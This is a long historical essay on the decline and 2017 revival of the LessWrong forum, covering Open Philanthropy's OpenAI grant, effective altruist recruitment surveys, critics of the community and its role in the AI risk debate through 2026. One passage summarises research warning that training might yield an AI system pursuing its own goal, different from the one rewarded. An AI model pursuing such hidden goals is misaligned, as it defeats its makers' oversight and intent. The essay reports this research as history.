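The survey gives little sign that researchers had become more frightened. On average, respondents gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 8% from a group of leading AI researchers in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. Respondents' forecasts also changed with the framing of the question. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062, but when asked about every occupation, they put the date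 at 2139. By 2016 many researchers accepted the argument about AI risk as reasonable without treating it as urgent, much as they had when they signed the open letter the year before.

### The OpenAI grant and its critics

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement in which it would give $10 million a year in general support, and Karnofsky would join the board and share oversight of safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the main benefit would come from this partnership, because if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would probably have far more influence than any organization working only on reducing risk.

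On the grant page, Open Philanthropy mentions an earlier disagreement with OpenAI about distributing AI widely. It cites two of OpenAI's own pages and Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?", so his essay had reached the funder as well as the founders. Open Philanthropy also discloses that Amodei and Christiano, who by then worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

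Members of the community objected in public. Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, titled his response *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. One commenter on the post considered whether the money was really for a good safety program that OpenAI's internal politics had made hard to fund. The commenter would have welcomed this, but thought it would make the published explanation "a gross misrepresentation". Open Philanthropy had invited such guesses by writing that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant. On its page about MIRI, it likewise gave only the main conclusions about the research agenda and promised the details later.

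Even so, Open Philanthropy was unusually open for a funder. It published most of the outside reviews of MIRI's papers and disclosed embarrassing personal ties. But who could take part before a decision had changed since 2012. For the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky's team privately consulted its advisers, AI laboratories and safety organizations, while critics such as Hoffman could respond only after the money was committed. A more active LessWrong would have produced more criticism of the grant, but still only after that commitment.

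Dependence on one funder can also make people less frank. Open Philanthropy noticed this with FLI, which was both its partner and an applicant for its money, and which did not always draw enough attention to problems. MIRI had a similar reason to be tactful once half its budget came from Open Philanthropy. But Nate Soares had already kept his pessimism about OpenAI to himself in December 2015, before Open Philanthropy had given MIRI anything.

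Large grants may also have reduced the pressure on organizations to explain their strategies. Peter McCluskey wrote in December 2016 that most of the newly funded organizations had not yet described a strategy clearly enough to make him optimistic about the spending. A group that depended on small donors from LessWrong had to persuade many strangers in public, while one with a large grant had to persuade a few people at Open Philanthropy. These people were better informed than most LessWrong readers, but they knew one another well and could easily make the same mistakes.

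## Whether losing a shared forum mattered: the arguments

As LessWrong declined, members of the rationalist community argued about what they were losing. In December 2015 Vaniver concluded that the site had largely done its job and that its members should probably close it. Eleven months later Anna Salamon of CFAR argued that the community could not do its most important work without a shared place to think. Others suspected that leaving LessWrong had been good for the community, because outsiders found the site embarrassing. Outside critics have mostly paid more attention to the community's rich backers than to the forum.

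### Vaniver's case for an archive

Before writing *LessWrong 2.0*, Vaniver had spoken to Nate Soares at MIRI and to the company that maintained the site. Both were willing to make and fund changes. Vaniver had also asked many of the departed writers about a coordinated return. Everyone who answered was sorry that the site had faded and interested in returning together. Saving the forum therefore looked possible, and Vaniver asked whether it was worth doing.

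Besides the comparison with a booster rocket, the answer included a list of jobs that people expected the site to do. Vaniver thought a forum could never do some of them. Direct work on AI risk or any other cause would happen at institutions with offices and employees, because people set those up when they really want something done. People also couldn't meet in person on a website, and they learned practical skills better at CFAR's workshops than from essays.

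That left three things people had used LessWrong for. Those with similar interests had learned about the same books, events and fundraisers there. Newcomers had asked for help when they got stuck in the Sequences, and members had advertised local meetups. Vaniver thought other tools, such as an edited page of links, a jointly written wiki or a mailing list, could serve each of these purposes better. The meetup listings were in a poor state by then. The site's map listed Brussels among the five meetups nearest to Vaniver, who lived in Austin, Texas.

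The proposal was either to make the site good at all three jobs or to stop new posts and comments and keep the old ones as an archive. Vaniver leaned heavily toward the archive and suggested two closing dates, the end of December or the site's anniversary on 5 March. One reason was to avoid misleading newcomers, who kept arriving through links to the old essays and might take the remaining members as typical of the community. Scott Alexander had described those members, with a few exceptions, as "some kind of pack of unquiet spirits" haunting an abandoned site.

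This claim is weaker than saying that fragmentation did no harm. Vaniver thought the community was already doing too little to collect its scattered writing, and wanted replacements in place before anyone closed the forum. One reader replied that they had liked having the essays, discussions and meetups in one place, and probably wouldn't bother with a separate site for each. Another, who had recently stopped commenting, doubted that any redesign would help without a strong leader who also wrote for the site.

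The rocket comparison describes well how concern about AI risk spread. MIRI raised more money as the forum declined, and nobody needed the forum to organize the Puerto Rico conference or to found OpenAI. But Vaniver measured success by MIRI's funding and publicity, which don't show whether an organization knows what to do.

### Salamon's case for one conversation

Salamon began from that difficulty. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, posted in November 2016, she wrote that the world was caught in "a deadly puzzle" and needed something like a miracle of good thought to get out. She believed the community had a real chance of helping, but only if its members thought about technical problems in AI safety, the wider world in which people would build AI, and their own methods of thinking. They would also have to do this cumulatively, each building on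 what others had worked out.

Salamon thought this would be much easier in what she called a single conversation, in which people reply to one another, share terms, and build on arguments that the group has come to accept as probably valid. If someone points out an apparent error, the writer takes it into account or answers it. All of this is easier when everyone can assume the others have read the same set of posts, which LessWrong had once provided. By 2016, Salamon wrote, five rationalists at a gathering could no longer assume that they had all read the same posts. Good writing was still appearing in many places, but a later writer could ignore the evidence in it and nobody would object.

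She also explained why good writers might leave even if everyone ended up worse off. Most of the benefit of a shared conversation goes to other people, so a writer who moves to a personal blog gains control and readers while everyone else loses out. Economists would call the conversation a public good. This fits Vaniver's finding that the departed writers all regretted the decline and had contributed to it. Salamon proposed treating posting on LessWrong as a civic duty, and she promised to post more herself, at least for a while. If her explanation was right, an appeal to duty was unlikely to be enough for long, since writers would still have the same reasons to leave.

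She based her claim that the community had a chance on its "track record", which she described in her first footnote. The most obvious item was that AI risk had become "relatively credible and mainstream". She attributed this largely to the direct and indirect effects of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who were active around the community "in 2008 or so", with significant help from the larger communities that grew up later. She also listed two items she called more controversial: these people had probably found promising ways to approach AI risk and other threats to humanity, and had arrived at forecasting techniques similar to those the psychologist Philip Tetlock later documented.

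LessWrong did not open to readers' own posts until March 2009. In 2008 these people were writing on Overcoming Bias and mailing lists or talking to one another, so the record is evidence of what a small circle can do. It also gives some support to the idea that a shared conversation helps, since Hanson and Yudkowsky had answered each other at length on the same blog, but much less to the idea that a forum where anyone can post does. Salamon may not have minded this, because she was open to using another site, such as the EA Forum. She preferred LessWrong because people could discuss a wider range of subjects there and link easily to the Sequences.

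### Spreading a worry and deciding what to do about it

Vaniver and Salamon were partly arguing about different things. Vaniver's best evidence was about spreading concern about AI, while Salamon was mainly interested in working out what people should do once they were concerned. Both could be right, since the community could win over Musk without a forum and still have needed one to work out what to advise him. Salamon blurred this distinction a little by citing the spread of concern as proof that the community could solve the problem. Persuading people that a danger exists takes different skills from finding a way out of it, and OpenAI had already shown that persuading people without having a plan can backfire.

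Their real disagreement was about who would do the thinking. Vaniver expected Yudkowsky and a research team to do it as paid work. This was reasonable for technical problems, and the specialists had begun to leave for mailing lists and smaller forums while LessWrong was still growing. Salamon herself noted that relatively small groups have often made intellectual progress. But the organizations employed few people to think about strategy, and people who didn't work for any of them were making the most important strategic decisions of 2015.

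It is doubtful whether LessWrong had ever been good at this kind of thinking. The best example in Salamon's favor is Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of MIRI, which drew public answers, and MIRI later fixed some of the faults he identified. But the exchange did not settle the main question, whether people could build AI as a tool. The reading group on *Superintelligence* is a weaker example for her, because its members had the least to say about strategy even though the forum still worked reasonably well when they met.

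Some replies to Salamon's post describe a related failure. One commenter missed the old "LW consensus", a core of ideas that members could take as settled. If a newcomer asked whether anything was real, members could send them to the Sequences and get on with more interesting questions. The commenter acknowledged that serious objections occasionally appeared, such as a series of posts arguing that people shouldn't use probability to represent uncertainty at all. Another commenter said that people sent to the Sequences too often found that their objection had already been raised in the comments there and never answered. This commenter thought the habit of sending people there was what made LessWrong look like a cult.

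By Salamon's standard, the second commenter is describing a conversation that had broken down. Shared texts save time only if they address the objection, and members who have accepted the texts are poorly placed to notice when they don't. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly complains that researchers in the later field of AI safety often share funders, offices and houses, and can mistake agreement among themselves for truth. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) But most of the closeness it describes is personal and financial, and would exist without any forum. A public forum at least lets strangers read an argument and object to it, which they can't do when the argument is made in a private conversation.

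Salamon was therefore probably right that the community had lost something useful, though she overrated how well the forum had worked. The loss was greatest in disputes where specialists, funders and critics would once have had to answer one another in public. Karnofsky had posted his doubts about MIRI on LessWrong, but Ben Hoffman posted his about the OpenAI grant on his own blog, where the lack of a shared audience made it easier for Karnofsky not to reply.

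### Whether leaving LessWrong improved the community's reputation

One argument for fragmentation came from Vaniver, who suspected that journalists could link to Alexander's blog more safely than to LessWrong. Vaniver similarly thought that CFAR had benefited from not being tied to LessWrong's "idiosyncrasies", and endorsed its decision to keep some distance.

The first person to reply to Salamon went further, saying that LessWrong suffered from "brand rust". Like MySpace or Yahoo, it had once been fashionable and would be very hard to make fashionable again, and people had painful associations with it, above all Roko's basilisk. The commenter wanted to archive the site and start a new one that collected links and had a clear owner. Slate Star Codex had appeared on the front page of RealClearPolitics, a political news site, and the commenter took this as a sign that Alexander gained readers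 by discussing the politics that LessWrong avoided. Another commenter doubted that the basilisk was the main cause of the damage and blamed a large influx of users who wanted to debate philosophy and had never read the Sequences.

Some later evidence supports the worry about reputation. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people about 34 organizations, writings and meeting places. Most respondents were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future and includes much of the work on AI risk. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the items associated with rationalist ideas tended to draw negative responses more often than the others. The survey reached people who had stayed, so it missed anyone these ideas had driven away completely. Academics may have been harsher still. According to Transformer, David Krueger wrote in 2023 that some established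 researchers looked at claims on LessWrong and concluded that its members were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident.

But none of this shows that the forum had to decline. Alexander could publish on his own blog, and CFAR could keep its distance, while LessWrong flourished. As Vaniver noted, Alexander hadn't needed to close his LessWrong account to start Slate Star Codex. The reputational benefit came from having other outlets, which can coexist with a busy forum as long as writers have time for both. Many didn't, so the respectable outlets took some of the forum's best material. That was a drawback of gaining respectability, and it would be odd to count it as a second benefit.

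The decline may even have hurt LessWrong's reputation. A journalist who looked up the site in 2015 would have found an old scandal and a large archive, but few of the writers who had made it worth reading were still posting.

### The critics who look at the money

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres explain the community's influence differently. In a 2024 paper, they group rationalism and effective altruism with five other movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They connect these movements to eugenics, partly through what they call the movements' obsession with IQ. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

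Money is a large part of Gebru and Torres's answer. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they name current and former billionaires who subscribe to these ideologies or to their vision of the future, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Together these billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the ideologies, which Gebru and Torres argue have motivated much of the funding and research aimed at AGI. If such wealth gave the community its power, losing a shared forum would have mattered little.

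Tens of billions doesn't fit the period of the forum's decline very well. Sebastian Farquhar's estimates for AI safety spending add up to about $22 million for 2014 to 2017, including his forecast for the last year. The larger figure must cover a much wider set of activities, a later period, or both. Money also can't explain why the donors cared, because somebody had to make the argument before they gave. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays before he gave money, and Karnofsky spent years arguing with the community before he directed any of Moskovitz's money to MIRI.

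In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. It covers Musk and Altman, who have fought each other in court over OpenAI's purpose. It also covers both people who want to build AGI and people who want to stop it, so the label alone doesn't show which of these someone will do. Gebru and Torres would reply that the hope and the fear are parts of the same outlook. OpenAI's history partly supports this, since its founders moved from one to the other within a few months.

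*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* gives a more detailed account from outside. It treats effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk as one community with shared ways of producing knowledge, and studies four of them: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. On this view, money and forums worked together. The community's members also spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which ensures that they continue to have a say in debates about AI.

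This last point is the closest to a claim that the community grew stronger by dispersing. But people who work in many institutions can still read the same forum, and they might well have more influence if they did. According to the same paper, Bankman-Fried's money also helped push these ideas into the mainstream in 2022. But Musk, Bostrom and the Puerto Rico conference had brought them to a wide public seven years earlier, before his fund existed. The critics are more convincing about how the community used its influence after 2020 than about how it first gained it.

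### What the recruitment surveys show

Neither Vaniver nor Salamon had figures for how many new people the forum brought in. Effective altruists, who have surveyed themselves since 2014, are the best available population for checking this, though an imperfect one. For *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues asked 813 members where they had first heard of the movement. LessWrong was the most common answer, given by 255 people (31%), more than twice as many as the next source, friends. It was also the most common answer when they asked which groups had helped people become more involved.

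LessWrong's share is far lower in the later surveys, which the research organization Rethink Priorities ran. The percentages below leave out people who skipped the question, which raises the 2014 figure from 31% to 34%.

| Survey | People who answered | First heard through LessWrong | Through 80,000 Hours | Through a friend or other personal contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 745 | 34% | 6% | 16% |
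| 2019 | 2,137 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 14% |
| 2020 | 1,912 | About 8% | 13% | 16% |

80,000 Hours is a charity that advises people on careers that do good. The 2019 figures come from Rethink Priorities, and the 2020 figures come from *EA Survey 2020*, by Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein. LessWrong's share fell again in the next survey, *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss.

LessWrong's decline as a recruiter looks severe partly because the starting figure is probably too high. Hurford and colleagues warned that they had shared their survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of several other large groups. Of the 813 respondents, 288 had reached the survey through LessWrong, more than had first heard of the movement there. In 2020, a quarter of respondents had come to the survey through 80,000 Hours, and when Moss and colleagues excluded them, the charity's share fell from 12.8% to around 8%. The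 same proportional correction would cut LessWrong's 2014 share from 34% to about 21%. This rough estimate probably overcorrects, because people who discovered the movement through a site are also likely to find the survey there. Even so, LessWrong's decline from 21% to 8% would be large.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer recruits. About 205 people named LessWrong in 2019, down from 255 earlier, but even another 255 would have made up only 12% of that year's much larger number of answers. Most of the fall in share could therefore have come from growth elsewhere. But each survey includes people who joined years before, so a forum that was still recruiting well should have added to its 255 every year, unless many of its earlier recruits had left or stopped answering surveys. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* found that people who had joined earlier were more likely to cite LessWrong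 and that newer members were more likely to cite 80,000 Hours, which also suggests that the forum was bringing in a shrinking share of new members.

Readers of the 2022 survey debated what such declines meant. One asked whether the older sites had become worse at recruiting, whether there were more routes into the movement, or whether any site does best in its early years because it first reaches the people who are easiest to recruit. Another pointed to Open Philanthropy, which by the commenter's count had spent at least $211 million on growing the longtermist side of the movement, including $2.6 million that 80,000 Hours spent on marketing in 2022. An unpaid forum was unlikely to keep its share of recruits against spending on that scale.

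Survey respondents also didn't always mean the forum when they answered "LessWrong". Those who discovered the movement through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story often chose LessWrong as their source, as Open Philanthropy noticed when it compared its own results with the 2020 figures. Yudkowsky published the story elsewhere and finished it in March 2015, so some of the later fall may reflect the end of a popular serial rather than the forum's decline.

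Effective altruists and people who work on AI risk aren't the same group. Of the 813 effective altruists surveyed in 2014, 332 counted AI risk among the causes they supported, compared with 579 for poverty. But respondents who came from LessWrong were more likely to care about threats to humanity's survival, so the forum's decline probably threatened support for work on AI risk more than support for malaria nets.

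### A cost that would appear late

Open Philanthropy's survey comes closer to the right population. Open Philanthropy invited people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to have especially valuable careers, and asked what had helped them get there. Half of them had encountered effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationality, by the age of 20. The median year of first contact was about 2015, and they then took roughly two to four years to come to the advisers' attention.

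A delay of that length weakens Vaniver's argument from MIRI's finances, because an organization can look healthy for several years after losing its main source of recruits. The money and publicity MIRI had in 2015 were partly due to readers who had discovered the community when LessWrong was busiest. If a student failed to find the subject in 2015 because the forum had declined, nobody would have noticed the gap until about 2017 to 2019, and any effect on senior posts would have appeared later still.

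The survey also suggests that the loss was limited. Rose puts Yudkowsky's writings in the group of influences that did best across several measures, along with Bostrom's works, FHI, 80,000 Hours and student groups. LessWrong is in a second group, with CFAR and OpenAI, that did well on only some measures. Rose thinks most of the reported influence dates from 2015 to 2018, which covers the forum's worst years. But Open Philanthropy combined LessWrong's results from before and after 2017, so part of the forum's score belongs to the rebuilt site. Open Philanthropy also asked people to count the Sequences separately from the forum. Yudkowsky's essays evidently kept attracting people when few members were discussing them, and they would have stayed online under Vaniver's plan for an archive.

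People named the few things that had helped them most, and Open Philanthropy sorted the answers it could into types. Among those answers, organizations received about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people about 30%, and books, blogs and other writings about 15%. Discussion platforms and local groups together received about 10%, and much of that went to student groups, so online forums had only a small part of the total. This is roughly what Vaniver would have predicted.

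However, a funder's survey of people its advisers already knew is likely to favor organizations, because funders meet people through organizations. The wording of the questions also affected the results. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but thirteenth or lower when they named influences unprompted. Its staff recommended mostly ignoring the high ranking, because they had run the survey and could see who wrote each answer.

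The survey covers only people who joined the community, so it has no record of a student who looked at LessWrong in 2016, saw little going on and left. It also doesn't show how many such students found another way in. At least 13 of the 217 respondents had come across two parts of the wider community separately, for example LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, before learning that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy hadn't asked about this and thought the true number was probably much higher. Having more separate routes meant that the community lost fewer people when one deteriorated.

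Salamon was worried about how well people reasoned together after they joined, so counting recruits also can't settle whether she was right. By 2020 the movement was drawing most of its members from sources other than LessWrong, and a newcomer who arrived through a podcast or a careers website might never have read the essays she wanted everyone to have in common. Rethink Priorities found in 2018 that members of the EA Forum were disproportionately likely to have first heard of the movement through LessWrong. This is partly because they had joined earlier, but it may also mean that LessWrong was especially good at finding people who like to argue in writing, and the conversation Salamon wanted depended on such people.

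## A later comparison: the revived LessWrong and the AI risk debate after 2017

LessWrong reopened in September 2017 with new software and a full-time staff. If losing a shared forum had reduced the rationalist community's influence, getting one back should have restored some of it. The later debate about AI risk offers only a rough test of this, because AI changed far more in these years than the forum did.

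### Who rebuilt the site, and why

Vaniver (Matthew Graves) had proposed archiving LessWrong in 2015 and was running it by 2017. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), he admits he lacked some of the skills and most of the time the job required, and says Oliver Habryka did most of the work. Habryka, who had just left the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked Vaniver on a New Year's Eve walk whether he could revive the site, then spent months learning to program well enough to do it.

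According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, Habryka and Ben Pace worked on the project full-time, while Graves supported and oversaw it part-time from MIRI. They started with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who had also helped with the code. The project was legally part of CFAR. MIRI, CFAR and the effective altruists, the payload in Vaniver's rocket comparison, thus all helped rebuild the forum.

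Habryka agreed with Salamon that the community needed a single conversation. He also valued LessWrong as a place where people without credentials could contribute to hard problems. When asked why the site had declined, he saw little reason to have expected it to succeed, since nobody had together the motivation, authority and resources to look after it. Even a small change to the old software could require three weeks of getting permissions and a newly hired contractor.

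Scott Alexander was skeptical of efforts to rescue the site. He thought Yudkowsky had a rare talent for making decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like one subject without sounding boring or like a crackpot. Other people's posts tended to sound like one or the other, so good writers grew embarrassed to appear beside them and left. Soon only newcomers who didn't know the site's reputation posted there, which made the reputation worse. Alexander expected the rescue efforts to address this last vicious circle and ignore what had started it.

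Habryka replied that any community that keeps taking in beginners will produce naive writing, as undergraduates do when asked for their opinions. He wanted beginners to keep posting, but on their own pages. Moderators and respected members would then be able to promote the best work to the front page.

Habryka also promised the main contributors that he would keep the site healthy for five years. When he interviewed authors and commenters, the reason they most often gave for staying away was that they expected it to decline again. His promise addressed that worry better than Salamon's appeal to civic duty, because even a public-spirited writer won't put much effort into a forum that everyone expects to fail.

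Vaniver had planned a vote among veteran members, with an archive as the fallback, but the project survived and the rebuilt site took over the old address. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure. According to the EA Forum, it had received about $5 million by July 2022, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and the Future Fund, which distributed Sam Bankman-Fried's. Bankman-Fried's company FTX then collapsed and Open Philanthropy ended its support, so LessWrong came to depend on Tallinn's fund and private donors.

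### Activity and the growing share of AI

| Period | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2016 | About 18,000 pageviews a day | |
| About 2019 | More than 100,000 visitors a month | |
| Autumn 2024 | About 44,000 visitors a week, 4,000 of them logged in | About 400 commenters and 1,000 to 2,000 comments a week |
| 2025 | 22 million pageviews, or about 60,000 a day | 748 posts in November |

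The monthly figure comes from Ruby, a member of the team, who added that only about a quarter of these visitors came directly to the site. The weekly figures come from a reply in *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*. Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, reports that by 2024 almost every measure was four to five times its 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. He was asking for donations, but Nuño Sempere, an outside evaluator quoted on the EA Forum, had also concluded in 2021 that the community had recovered from its decline.

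Most of the measures peaked in 2023. Habryka attributes this mainly to the launch of ChatGPT and to two pieces by Yudkowsky, one of them an article in *TIME*. Public attention was therefore sending people to LessWrong, so the forum and the public debate growing together would be weak evidence of which was driving the other. Traffic reached a new record in 2025, but by then chatbots were referring hundreds or thousands of people to the site every day. Submissions had also more than tripled, and the moderators rejected many AI-written posts.

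The subject matter of LessWrong changed too. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) reports that no main topic accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. Posts about AI then multiplied from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, while the number on rationality and most other subjects stayed about the same. The post attributes the increase to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" announcement, to impressive new systems such as the image generator DALL-E 2, and to programs that had begun training people for careers in AI safety. LessWrong's members were early to the subject, though they were partly reacting to progress in AI that the public would notice later.

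The team worried that the large number of AI posts would drive away people with other things to contribute. It wrote new introductions to the site's older material on reasoning and made that material more prominent. One reader who replied had hidden the AI posts because they caused severe anxiety, and had considered blocking the whole site.

Another reply is more damaging to the case for a shared forum. The commenter read almost none of the AI posts because most didn't cite earlier work, which made it impossible to tell at a glance whether an author had a new idea, was explaining an old one better, or had unknowingly reinvented it. Salamon had wanted one site so that people would build on one another's arguments. By 2022 they were all writing in the same place again, but many still weren't building on earlier arguments.

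### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some of the most important people in AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. The statement used the words "risk" and "extinction", neither of which had appeared in FLI's 2015 letter.

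Nonprofits still publicized AI risk much as they had in 2015, by writing short texts and using the names of eminent signatories to get them into the press.

LessWrong may have helped lead to the pause letter. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who had once led the forum's reading group on Bostrom's book, posted "Let's think about slowing down AI" there. A reader whom Habryka quotes says that her essay ran counter to the prevailing view and helped change it. If so, the forum had helped with strategy, the subject its members had neglected in 2015. But the reader was describing opinion within the community, and GPT-4, released about a week before the letter, is a much more obvious reason for the letter's timing.

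Viktoriya Krakovna, the FLI co-founder who had announced the institute on LessWrong in 2014, became a safety researcher at DeepMind and kept reading the forum. She has several times referred people to another of Grace's essays, a list of weaknesses in the argument about AI risk. This shows that people close to FLI were using the forum in these years, but it doesn't connect the forum to the letter.

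Hinton's signature is even harder to trace to LessWrong. He had signed the 2015 letter while playing down the danger, and he said the abilities of the new language models changed his mind. Habryka cites him as the kind of person whose conversion would matter enormously, but does not credit the forum with it.

### A scenario and a book, 2025

*AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following few years, came out in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, wrote it with help from Scott Alexander. It had more than nine million views by the end of the year, though some were probably repeat views by the same people, and the vice president of the United States read it.

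LessWrong's part here is much easier to document than in anything from 2014 or 2015. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting publicly on the forum. In March 2021 he posted "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. Habryka quoted an AI safety analyst who considered its ideas the best available way to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Alexander had also written on LessWrong years earlier.

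Lightcone designed the scenario's website. Habryka, who was again raising money, credited his team with around 30% of the scenario's impact and the writers with the other 70%. Even if his estimate is right, the credit is for design and branding, which a good web studio could also have done, and not for any discussion on LessWrong. The team that ran the forum had become one of the institutions that Vaniver expected to do the direct work.

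Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligent machine built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had set out much of the case on LessWrong in June 2022, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", so the forum's readers could have criticized most of it three years before it reached the general public. MIRI and a commercial publisher then turned the case into a *New York Times* bestseller. Lightcone worked on the website and the marketing, for which Habryka claimed about 7% of the credit. He also tried and failed to get the publisher to replace a cover he considered horrible.

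In 2014 the argument about AI risk could reach respectable readers only with the backing of Bostrom and Oxford, but by 2025 Yudkowsky could reach them under his own name. LessWrong had kept his writing in circulation, but the larger difference was surely that readers had now talked to ChatGPT and no longer needed an academic's endorsement to take the subject seriously.

### Raising money for a candidate

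Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote a bill to regulate AI, ran for Congress in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future, a political group funded by investors in OpenAI, spent more than $7 million on advertisements against him.

LessWrong readers had started giving to Bores the previous October. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, asked them for money and tried to calculate its effect. His best guess was that $85,000 given on Monday 20 October would raise Bores's chance of winning by 1%, so a $3,500 gift would raise it by about 0.04%. When he published *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026), a commenter quoted the earlier estimate and pointed out that the new one was lower. It was bold to make such estimates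 for an election eight months away, but they gave readers something definite to dispute. One commenter said that calculations this thorough were "vanishingly rare" in public work on threats to humanity.

In *The AI midterms have already begun*, Hashim reports that many commenters said they were giving the $7,000 maximum to Bores and the same to Scott Wiener, another candidate who favored AI safety rules. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, apparently a record for a House candidate, and Hashim thinks the posts might be part of the reason. This is plausible, since about 170 people giving the maximum would have supplied the whole sum. But nobody has counted how many of the donors came from LessWrong, and the essay *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* also appeared on the EA Forum.

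*Coming Around to Political Donations* describes how one member gave to Bores, then to several other candidates whom Neyman's group and others had recommended, and decided to make politics the main focus of future giving.

The forum's donors gave early, but AI companies and their employees soon had far more to spend. Groups partly funded by Anthropic put more than $10 million into helping Bores, over eight times what he had raised on his first day. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Public First Action had more than $50 million, and that Anthropic had given it $20 million. That gift was nearly twice Farquhar's forecast for the whole AI safety field's spending in 2017. Anthropic's employees also gave candidates more than $880,000 of their own money by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be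 its secret weapon in the midterms*. Some of these employees probably read LessWrong, but they had other reasons to follow AI policy.

Even so, LessWrong's members heard about Bores in October 2025 in time to act, and with an estimate of what acting would accomplish. In 2015 they had learned of the Puerto Rico conference and OpenAI only after the fact. The difference is partly that small donors can contribute to a congressional campaign but can't take part in a private dinner in Palo Alto. But many people could also act on the same argument on the same day because they were reading the same site, which is harder to arrange when readers are spread across a dozen blogs.

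### Research agendas and company practice

Salamon's claim was mainly about thinking, so research is the best place to look for a benefit. Habryka says that in 2017 a newcomer would have needed more than 200 hours to learn AI alignment from public writing, if it was possible at all. Most of the knowledge passed through conversations with a few people around MIRI and Paul Christiano. In 2018 his team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for specialists whose posts also appear on LessWrong. He thinks 20 to 30 hours of reading was enough by 2020. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, was less positive, judging that the new forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

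One sequence of posts comes close to what Salamon had hoped for. In 2018 Alex Zhu, an independent researcher, published a long Q&A on Christiano's research agenda. Yudkowsky, who disagreed with Christiano about a great deal, responded to it. Evan Hubinger said Zhu's post gave him his first understanding of the agenda as a whole and was a major reason he came to work on it. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization", which warned that training might produce a system with its own goal, different from the one its makers were rewarding. Shah credited the paper with starting a public conversation about a problem that people had discussed relatively little. Hubinger later joined Anthropic.

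So someone outside the inner circle explained an idea, a critic replied publicly, and a reader changed what he worked on. In 2015 this would more likely have happened in private. The forum also encouraged people to publish work they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2021 that it had made him feel better about polishing and posting dialogues that had been private. Christiano wrote "What Failure Looks Like", one of his most influential essays, only for the Alignment Forum, although he had his own blog.

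Habryka chose these testimonials for a fundraising appeal, so they were unlikely to include people whom the forum had misled or bored. Hubinger and his colleagues also wrote up their ideas as an ordinary paper, which would have found some readers without the forum. But the testimonials come from researchers who describe their own work and name particular posts, which is better evidence than anyone has for the forum's influence on Musk or Altman.

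There is less evidence about companies. Habryka says that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. That may well be true, but a founder can absorb an idea without running the company differently because of it. OpenAI's founders had already shown that people could believe in AI risk and still act very differently from what those warning about it wanted.

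Government officials picked up some of the vocabulary. Lina Khan, who headed the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her "p(doom)", the probability she gave to an AI catastrophe. Habryka traces the term to comments on LessWrong. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's AI safety summit, was struck that people he met in China listed much the same risks as a typical LessWrong post. He didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal. People in both countries could have reached the same list through academic papers, or by thinking about the same machines.

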